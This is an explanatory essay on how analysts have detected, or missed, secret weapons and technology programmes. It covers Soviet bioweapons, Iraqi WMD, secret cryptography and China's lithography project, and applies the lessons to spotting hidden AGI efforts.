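Meselson and colleagues estimated the amount released at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. American defence intelligence had estimated up to 10 kg, and American weapons veterans laughed at the lower figure. The difference matters because a tiny leak could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. The wind showed where the anthrax had come from and on which day, but not why the site had it. That became clear only later, when people from inside the programme explained that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

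### Why satellites and the treaty had not settled it

In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis recalls that by the late 1980s British analysts firmly believed there was a substantial secret programme and knew "quite a lot of the bones", but had little detail about the weapons. Satellites could not provide that detail because bacteria are grown indoors, in steel vessels called fermenters, and a factory that grows anthrax for weapons can look from above like one that makes vaccines.

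The treaty did not help, because it gave no country the right to inspect suspected sites. According to the Maryland slides, Britain's draft had included verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The United States could only protest about Sverdlovsk, which it did six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the treaty.

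Davis argues that the treaty made Western governments less watchful because they thought the problem was solved. They closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let specialists retire. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official described the biological threat as nebulous. Davis was one of the analysts who struggled to be heard, so he isn't neutral, but the size of the eventual surprise supports his argument.

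### Pasechnik and the inspections of 1991

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He revealed an effort ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments protested jointly in Moscow the following May.

Soviet leaders had already been arguing about how much to admit. Hoffman (2010) published some of their papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging a little information with the Americans about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the country had said, and the foreign ministry withdrew the idea. After the May protest, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader,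 a very selective account of the programme. The Maryland lecturer counted only four men in the leadership who knew everything, so even a well-placed spy in the Kremlin might have learned little.

The official reply to the protest denied everything. When Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, delivered it to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibekov, better known as Ken Alibek, later defected too.

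Gorbachev nevertheless let a British-American team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Kelly (2002), a member of the team, describes the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement*. Negotiating the terms had taken so long that the hosts had time to clean up and rehearse their explanations.

At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules and kept the inspectors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing germ aerosols. Davis got into a steel chamber built for explosive tests, but the light did not work, and when a colleague handed him a torch, an official grabbed it and would not let go. The inner door was badly dented, and the hosts said workmen had used a hammer to make it fit. At Vector, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts passed off milling machines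 as equipment for grinding salt. The inspectors could not study documents or take their own photographs, and their itinerary included no Defence Ministry laboratories.

Kelly concludes that the visits bore out what Pasechnik had told the British about these sites but produced no conclusive proof of an offensive programme. The equipment and the absurd answers made one much more likely, but each piece of evidence had some peaceful explanation. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the visits, confirmed the deception after he defected in 1992. That year Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Western teams visited more sites until January 1994, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to them.

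A Soviet team inspected four American sites in December 1991. It saw derelict weapons-filling lines and decaying bunkers from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. The claim was self-serving, but a programme that ended long ago can be hard to tell from one that is paused, because both can leave the same buildings behind.

### The enrichment method nobody was watching for

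Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's nuclear facilities. But its inspectors checked the sites and material that Iraq had declared, and they largely missed a secret weapons programme (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*).

Iraq's biggest effort used electromagnetic separation, the method for which the Manhattan Project borrowed the Treasury's silver. A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a slightly tighter curve than the rest and land in a separate collector. The method uses a lot of electricity and yields little, and the United States stopped using it to make bomb uranium soon after the Second World War.

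Calutrons use magnetic fields to separate uranium isotopes. Western specialists considered them obsolete and paid more attention to Iraq's purchases for centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas. Iraq could build much of the calutron equipment itself, using published descriptions. After the Gulf War a defector told American officials about the calutrons, and in June 1991 UN inspectors photographed lorries carrying parts of them away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

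The analysts had been watching for the method a sensible engineer would choose. Anyone looking for a secret AGI programme could make a similar mistake by tracking only the newest Nvidia chips, because a government might accept older chips and higher electricity bills.

Iraq's biological programme left a better clue in its orders for growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories raise bacteria. The medical review *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule* records that UN inspectors learned Iraq had ordered tons of it, although its hospitals used only 200 kg a year. Hospital use was a good cover for buying growth medium, but not in that quantity. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted filling weapons with them only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and former weapons chief, defected the next month. Kamel also told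 the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but this part of his account had much less influence.

### Sixty thousand aluminium tubes

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so foreign agencies lost their best source of new information. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The main physical evidence for the nuclear claim was an order for aluminium tubes.

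In 2001 Iraq had tried to buy about 60,000 of them. The CIA thought they were rotors, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more probably casings for a small artillery rocket that Iraq already made. Both sides were looking at the same features:

| Feature | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
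|---|---|---|
| High-strength alloy | Suitable | The alloy Iraq already used |
| 81 mm wide, 900 mm long | Narrow for a modern rotor | The rocket's own dimensions |
| Walls 3.3 mm thick | Too thick without extensive reworking | A match |
| Very tight tolerances | Expected | Stricter than such a rocket seemed to need |
| Secretive purchasing | Expected | Also expected, because sanctions banned the import |

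Only the tight tolerances of the aluminium tubes suggested centrifuges rather than rockets. Investigators later found that Iraqi engineers had tightened them while trying to make an inaccurate rocket fly straighter. Iraq would have had to hide the purchase whether the tubes were for centrifuges or rockets, so the secrecy, which impressed many people at the time, should have counted for almost nothing.

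Bayes' rule shows that the order was weak evidence of a centrifuge programme. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts with a 30% belief that Iraq has revived its programme. The rocket factory exists either way and has a 50% chance of placing such an order. A revived centrifuge programme would have a separate 5% chance of placing one, which is low because the tubes suit it badly. The chance of seeing an order is then 50% without a centrifuge programme and 52.5% with one, so the analyst's belief should rise from 30% to about 31%. The order was evidence of a centrifuge programme only to the extent that such a programme made it more likely, but much of the argument was about whether the tubes could serve as rotors, which they could with enough work.

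Public statements left out the doubts. Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, told CNN in September 2002 that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Key False Statements*. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

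### What the inquiries concluded

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no sign of biological weapons work after the mid-1990s, and accepted that the tubes were for rockets. It also concluded that Saddam had hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended, so the agencies had been more accurate about his intentions than about the weapons he had.

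In 2005, President Bush's commission on weapons intelligence concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraqi weapons, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. It found no political pressure that had changed the analysts' judgements, but the Sun Journal reported that it did find a working environment that discouraged scepticism about the conventional wisdom. The commission had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence.

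Britain's Butler review, which reported in July 2004, was less critical of the analysts. It concluded that British intelligence had been right to consider the centrifuge explanation and had at first treated it with proper caution. The review was more critical of the government's public dossier, which made the case look stronger than it was by leaving out the fact that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering.

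Both inquiries criticised the reliance on a few human sources. The American claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon factories rested largely on a story invented by one Iraqi refugee in Germany, codenamed Curveball. American intelligence officers did not question him directly until after the war. His story would have sounded plausible to anyone who knew that the Soviet programme had aimed to build mobile production units, as Davis wrote in 1999.

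Pasechnik was also a single source at first, but he had run one of the institutes he described, and the British could compare his account with years of earlier intelligence. Inspectors then visited four of the sites, and Alibek later independently confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. Knowledgeable people still disagree about important details. Davis maintains that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles ready to carry plague, while the Maryland lecturer denies that such a weapon existed and points out that Alibek did not mention it when he was debriefed.

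Analysts also read concealment as proof of a programme. Iraq had lied for years, obstructed inspectors and destroyed weapons in secret without keeping adequate records, so it could not prove that they were gone. According to the Survey Group, Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons. Iraq had ended its programme by 2002, but Kelly, who had helped to inspect both countries, wrote that year that it was only "remotely possible" that Russia and Iraq had truly done so.

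Obstruction is weak evidence of a secret programme when innocent parties obstruct too. Kelly recounts that the drug company Pfizer resisted a Russian visit to its American plants so strongly that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene, though the company was protecting only trade secrets. AI companies would surely resist inspections for the same reason.

Having missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, analysts were more likely to overestimate its weapons programmes in 2002. The Butler review found that they tended to overreact to earlier mistakes, which pushed their assessments towards the worst case. They had once taken a lack of evidence to mean there was no programme, and after learning about the calutrons they were reluctant to do so again. But inspectors had missed the programme before 1991 because they visited only declared sites. From 1991 to 1998 they could go almost anywhere,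 so a lack of evidence from those years deserved more trust. A government that had once underestimated a rival's AI would be prone to the same overcorrection.

### AI beside germs and uranium

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. Of the three compared here, uranium enrichment is the easiest to judge. Centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but few organisations have a legitimate use for them. Inspectors who get inside a plant can also measure how far the uranium has been enriched, even if the plant is under a mountain, like Iran's at Fordow.

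A biological weapons programme is much easier to hide, because thousands of companies and hospitals own fermenters. But a large one eventually needs some equipment with hardly any peaceful use, such as lines for filling bombs and chambers for exploding them. This is why the hosts at Obolensk were so worried about a torch. An accident can also expose the programme by killing people downwind.

AI is more dual-use than either, since a secret programme buys the same things as a commercial one. Inspectors could search all of a secret AGI data centre and find only equipment that a cloud company would also own. Allison and Herzog point out that commercial demand pushes companies to make their models good at mathematics, coding and science all at once, so a model built for office work or drug discovery also acquires abilities useful for weapons.

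The scale of AI development, though, makes it harder to hide than biological work. A laboratory can keep a smallpox sample in a freezer and grow more when needed, while a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips for months. Many organisations can justify owning a hundred AI chips, but very few can justify a hundred thousand. An unexplained order of that size would be too large for most cover stories, as Iraq's tons of growth medium were, unless the buyer was one of the handful of companies that place such orders anyway.

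## Research that stays unpublished: secret cryptography and the watch on Chinese AI papers

A mathematical discovery doesn't require the factories and large purchases that Soviet and Iraqi weapons scientists needed, and a better way of training AI models is closer to mathematics than to uranium enrichment. Governments have kept some discoveries in cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, secret for decades.

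### The discovery GCHQ kept for 27 years

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, argued in an internal paper that this was unnecessary. In public-key cryptography, as the idea is now called, the recipient makes a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

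Ellis showed that such a system was possible but could not find the mathematics. Clifford Cocks, who had joined GCHQ about two months earlier, found it in November 1973. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy while recovering them from the product is very hard. Cocks later recalled that he solved the problem at home in about half an hour and kept the answer in his head overnight because the rules forbade him to write it down there. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a second method, based on a different hard problem, the discrete logarithm.

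Academics soon caught up. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. It became known as RSA, after their initials, and now protects much of the internet. GCHQ disclosed its earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The secret lasted because there was so little to notice. Only a handful of people knew it, and they all already worked under secrecy laws. GCHQ built no plant and ordered no special equipment, since the computers of the time were too slow to make the idea practical. No one stopped publishing either, because cryptography had almost no open literature in 1970 and Cocks had only just left university. Even a reader as alert as Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that fission papers were missing, would have found no similar gap.

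Others still made the same discovery despite GCHQ's silence, reaching the idea about six years later and a workable method about four years later than GCHQ had. A government with a secret advance in AI algorithms might keep it secret as well as GCHQ did and still lose its lead as quickly. It would probably also have to test the advance on a large cluster of chips, which GCHQ never had to do.

The case can't show how often such secrets hold, because historians know only about those that someone eventually disclosed.

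### What the DES cipher gave away

A published product can contain evidence of unpublished research. Outsiders took about fifteen years to understand such evidence in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977.

DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds. In each round, eight small tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. IBM had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and did not explain how it had chosen the tables. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

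In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would produce reveal information about the key. The attack was very effective against several other ciphers, but against the full DES it needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. When Biham and Shamir changed the S-boxes, DES became much weaker.

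IBM seemed unlikely to have found such resistant tables by luck. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, confirmed that IBM had known about the attack by 1974. After talks with the NSA, the company had kept its design reasoning secret because explaining it would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers.

The critics were right that the tables hid something, but wrong about what it was. They had a stronger case about the key's length. The NSA had persuaded IBM that 56 bits was enough, and in 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key of that length in 56 hours.

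An AI model with abilities that no published method could explain would be similar evidence of secret research. It would be weak evidence of a government programme, though, because companies also keep their training methods secret.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

AI models have recently begun to find weaknesses in ciphers themselves. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, from the leading American AI company Anthropic, described attacks on HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. On 30 November, Anthropic published theoretical work on lattices, the mathematics behind the standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

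Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had also found weaknesses that they did not publish. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, they and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing their progress privately with the government since the summer. The public learned about three separate restrictions within a week:

- **OpenAI's instruction to its staff.** On 30 November, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* revealed that Mark Chen, the company's research chief, had told researchers to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. The fields he named included factoring and discrete logarithms, the two problems that Cocks and Williamson had used. The news came from an internal message that the outlet had seen, and any remaining work was to be "need-to-know", as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI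 Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, relates.
- **The NSA's reported request.** On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to be confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request was already some weeks old.
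- **The companies' own limits.** In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies announced that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The companies have confirmed only the limits in their joint statement. In it they do not mention a pause, and they defend this kind of research on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time to act. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not tell whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). An agency could truthfully say that even after asking for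 a pause in one narrow field, so the reported request remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

This secret lasted some months, compared with 27 years for GCHQ's, partly because more people knew and some talked to reporters. The government also had a reason to speak that GCHQ never had, because the owners of vulnerable systems could not replace the weak ciphers unless someone warned them. On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). A secret AGI programme would give its government no such reason to go public, so it might well stay hidden longer.

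### Working out what the NSA left out

The announcement did not name the weak ciphers. That same day, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda tried to identify them from the advice the NSA had published alongside it. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the agency told operators to look for every elliptic curve except two large ones. Elliptic curves underlie a family of public-key methods, and the 256-bit versions protect much everyday web and messaging traffic. The NSA's warning covered these and other methods that usually rely on curves of about that size, but it still accepted RSA as a stopgap.

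Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would need much better quantum computers to be a threat, and the NSA had not mentioned any.

Other evidence partly supports him. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected what well-placed people were saying that week. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard from a source he trusted that one of the 256-bit curves was broken. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought everyone was reading too much into the advice. As of 6 December, neither the government nor the companies had identified the affected standards, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography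 research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

In 2015 the NSA published a list of approved methods for top-secret information that left out the 256-bit curves. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency already knew about the weakness. The reasoning resembles the DES case, but the evidence is much weaker. The DES tables resisted one particular attack so well that chance was an unlikely explanation. An agency that protects top-secret files would choose larger keys anyway, as a safety margin. Valsorda points out that the NSA's newer list also requires the largest versions of the quantum-resistant methods, because the agency aims for the same high level of security throughout.

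### How CSET watches Chinese research

Analysts can also start from what researchers do publish. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used public sources to investigate who in China was working towards general AI, and how. They designed a "watchboard", a monitoring system meant to alert analysts to important developments.

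They first chose three fields to watch: mainstream machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. They avoided the usual idea of AGI because tying it to human intelligence might lead analysts to overlook a system that reached similar abilities in another way. Watching only large language models could repeat the mistake made over Iraq, where analysts looked for centrifuges and missed the calutrons.

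CSET next compiled a seed list of about 30 organisations, using Chinese websites it considered reliable. It chose them for their professional standing, achievements, published research and stated aims. One was Baidu Research, part of the search company Baidu, which leads a national laboratory that announced plans in 2017 for a general AI research platform. Another was Alibaba's research academy, which in 2021 announced a very large model and the goal of making it the world's leading AGI model.

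CSET started a database with the people, institutions and research on this list, then added lists of keywords and indicators. Choosing the keywords takes knowledge of Chinese. The usual term for general AI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but some writers put the words in a different order, and a search for one version can miss the other.

CSET found work in all three fields, at companies, universities and state laboratories, and judged that the state was involved throughout. It neither dismissed the prospect of human-level AI nor treated it as especially likely. It acknowledged that it might have missed a breakthrough "happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

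A secret institute that had never published anything would not have qualified for the seed list. The watchboard is better suited to detecting changes at known institutions. It also records normal activity, and without that record nobody could tell that something had gone missing.

In 2025 CSET published a study of Wuhan, a large inland city that had drawn far less foreign attention than Beijing or Shenzhen. Branches of leading Beijing institutes were working there with Huawei and the local government to put AI into factories, public services and city administration. CSET considers this a possible alternative route to AGI, in which systems would learn from the real world rather than mainly from text.

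CSET pieced all of this together from public Chinese sources. Foreign observers had paid little attention to Wuhan because few of them read Chinese local documents. It is much less certain whether Wuhan's projects could lead to AGI, and a city competing for money and talent has good reason to describe ordinary automation in ambitious terms.

### Is China pursuing AGI as a nation?

Those who think so can cite the country's most senior leaders. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and sought a "first-mover advantage". Hannas and colleagues take this to imply a lead that keeps growing, because AI might produce better versions of itself. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The city of Beijing issued measures to promote it the next month, and a research institute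 there has the term in its name. The head of Alibaba and the founder of DeepSeek have both said their goal is AGI.

Sceptics answer that the key term often means something more modest. It can be translated as "general-purpose AI", and the Politburo used it five months after the release of ChatGPT, when officials everywhere were discussing chatbots. CSET's own reading is consistent with their view. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, Hannas and colleagues concluded that the term refers to more broadly capable AI, which might match, exceed or fall short of human intelligence.

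Sceptics also point to the central government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which tells officials mostly to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Its main targets are for how widely people use AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has argued that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence and that Western talk of such a race could start one.

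The documents are good evidence that many Chinese institutions want AI with much broader abilities, and that national leaders approve. They are much weaker evidence of a centrally run crash programme. Better evidence of one would be a dedicated budget, a single body with authority over rival companies, or an order for those companies to pool their chips.

The same standard should apply to the United States. A Chinese analyst who searched American documents for "AGI" would find many companies promising to build it and an official commission recommending a Manhattan Project for it, but neither would prove that the US government was running such a project.

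Even where policy documents make a government's aims clear, they are unlikely to reveal how large a programme is or how far it has got.

### When silence is informative

Missing papers are a weaker clue in AI than they were for Flerov, because leading AI companies normally keep some of their research to themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

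Silence from a university researcher is therefore much stronger evidence of a secret programme than silence from a company researcher. Suppose that 30% of leading company researchers stop publishing in a given year for ordinary reasons, compared with 3% of similar university researchers, and that 80% of those who join a secret programme stop. If an analyst initially gives a 1% chance that a particular researcher has joined, silence should raise it to about 3% for the company researcher and 21% for the university researcher.

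Even the 21% figure rests on the generous assumption that 1% of researchers had been secretly recruited, or 20 out of 2,000 university researchers. If only two had been recruited, the chance that a researcher who stopped publishing had joined the secret programme would be below 3%, because about 60 others would have stopped for ordinary reasons.

Analysts can reduce these false alarms by looking for more specific patterns:

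- **Authors:** several established members of one university group stop publishing at about the same time but do not appear at a company or another university. Groups often leave together to found a start-up, but a start-up usually registers a company, advertises jobs and looks for investors.
- **Topics:** papers on a promising question dry up at several rival institutions at once, while work on neighbouring questions continues. Competitors rarely have a commercial reason to fall silent together. The topic may simply have gone out of fashion, which is less likely if researchers abroad are still making progress on it.
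- **Institutes:** a laboratory publishes less while it continues to hire people and buy equipment. If its budget had been cut, all three would normally fall.

Papers that appear to be missing may still exist. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from its theses and conference papers. A foreign analyst who counted the documents available there would have seen a sudden drop even if Chinese researchers were publishing as much as before. Papers by researchers with common Chinese names are also hard to attribute, because many researchers' names are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet.

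Selective secrecy is harder to detect. Anthropic published attacks in July 2026 and more theory in November, so anyone counting its cryptography papers that year would have thought the company was becoming more open. Those papers left out the findings that worried the government.

A government could arrange the same thing on purpose by letting its recruits keep publishing minor work. Analysts would then have to judge whether the new papers were as good as the recruits' earlier ones, which takes experts in the field and is hard to do from a keyword list.

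## China's secret lithography project in Shenzhen: hiding the people

A Chinese state project in Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, reportedly hid its recruits by giving them false names. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that the project was trying to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips. A government can also hide its recruits by letting them keep publishing under their own names.

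The project builds chipmaking tools, not AI models, although the headline of Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) could suggest otherwise. It is still a close recent parallel to a secret AGI programme because it is a peacetime effort that depends on a few specialists.

### The machine and the laboratory

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines make their light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focus it with mirrors that take months to produce. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, for about $250 million each. It has never sold one to a customer in China, and the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block such sales.

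According to Reuters, former ASML engineers copied the company's design in a guarded laboratory and finished a prototype in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype's main weakness was its optics, because the team had struggled to obtain any as good as the mirrors the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

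People inside the project compared it to the Manhattan Project. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes that involves thousands of engineers. It keeps its own teams apart so that they don't know what the others are doing. Employees on its semiconductor teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography parts while a camera films each desk.

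One veteran engineer from ASML received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. The false names could hide the recruits' identities from other workers at the site, but not from people who had worked with them at ASML.

### How long the secret lasted

The finished prototype stayed out of public view for most of 2025. By then, China's wider campaign for chip self-sufficiency was about six years old, and its goals were public. Reuters does not say when the work in Shenzhen began.

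In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. The prototype probably already existed. He could still be right, because ASML took 18 years, from 2001 to 2019, to get from its own first prototype to commercial chips.

Insiders exposed the project by telling Reuters that a prototype existed. Reuters relied mainly on two people who knew about the project, and others confirmed parts of their account, including the false identities. It also used recruitment policies, patent filings and auction listings, but these showed only that China was looking for lithography experts and equipment. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies.

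Neither the Chinese government nor Huawei answered Reuters' questions, so the account rests on anonymous sources whose motives outsiders can't judge. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean specialist in EUV technology, suspects China announces prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its export restrictions are futile. A leak could serve the same purpose. But nothing indicates that this one was deliberate, and the sources also said that the prototype was crude and that the restrictions had slowed China down.

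Later reports suggest that China still has a long way to go:

- In August 2026 the prototype had still not made any chips, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China was producing about five lithography machines a year, of an older type that uses deep-ultraviolet light, while ASML was producing 130.
- In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relayed a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine of the older type contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. This fits Reuters' account of engineers who salvage old ASML equipment and buy parts through intermediaries.
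- In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, publicly unveiled an EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have light sources of hundreds of watts, and the experts Jo consulted doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade.

Chinese organisations were therefore hiding one EUV effort while advertising another. The amount of publicity says little about how far the country has got.

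### What the movements of specialists reveal

Most personnel signatures have an ordinary explanation:

| What an outsider might notice | Why a secret programme could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually generous job offers for a narrow skill | The programme needs people who have done the work before | Companies compete for scarce staff |
| A researcher stops travelling abroad | Security officers forbid it | Visa problems, family, cost or a general travel rule |
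| A researcher stops giving talks | The work is classified | The employer is protecting commercial secrets |
| An online profile goes stale or disappears | The researcher may not name the new employer | Many people neglect their profiles or want to avoid recruiters |
| Several specialists move to the same city | The programme has a central laboratory there | A company has opened an office, or a start-up has hired a group |
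| Someone works under an alias | The programme is hiding who its staff are | Fear of lawsuits, sanctions or harassment |

An alias is the strongest of these clues, because few ordinary employers issue false identity cards. It is also the hardest for an outsider to see. Anyone can check whether someone has stopped updating their profile, but so many people do that it is almost no evidence of secret work.

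The recruitment offers were partly public. In 2019 China began an aggressive campaign to attract semiconductor experts working abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help buying a home, according to government documents that Reuters reviewed. In March 2025 a state optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. One of Reuters' sources said the institute had helped get the prototype working. An analyst who saw the advertisement could have concluded that China badly wanted EUV machines, but not that it had built one.

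Outsiders could also follow individual careers. Lin Nan, who had run ASML's work on light sources, moved to a state institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light in 18 months. Reuters names him as a recruit of the national campaign but does not place him in the Shenzhen laboratory. Anyone who read patents could have discovered his move, which was evidence of what China was working on.

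Many of the Shenzhen team's recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. The team recruited them partly because they faced fewer professional constraints. They also suited a secret project because few people expect a retired engineer to give talks or update a profile, and their silence attracts little attention. Retirement would be less useful cover for an AI programme, since many leading AI researchers are young. Young researchers could instead say that they had joined a start-up that was not ready to discuss its product, which is common enough to be believable.

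### Passports and travel permits for AI staff

China has open, nationwide reasons to keep AI experts at home, and it has quickly tightened its restrictions on them. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. In 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that had begun at DeepSeek earlier that year.

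On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, now needed official approval to travel abroad. According to the full article, published by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Some engineers previously had to report foreign trips but did not necessarily need permission.

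China then published two sets of rules. From July, new rules on outbound investment limited companies' ability to send technical staff across borders, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes. From 15 September, officials could impose exit bans on citizens who had broken technology export rules and might endanger "industrial or technological security". A political scientist quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

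Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, points out that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction.

A government hiding an AGI programme would impose restrictions like these, but so would one worried about losing technology and talent. China has long limited travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. It also had a recent commercial reason to worry, because Manus, an AI company founded in China, had moved to Singapore and agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. Beijing then ordered the companies to undo the deal. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were not necessarily connected to Manus, but that preventing leaks was an important aim.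 The United States makes many people with security clearances report private foreign travel in advance, whatever they work on.

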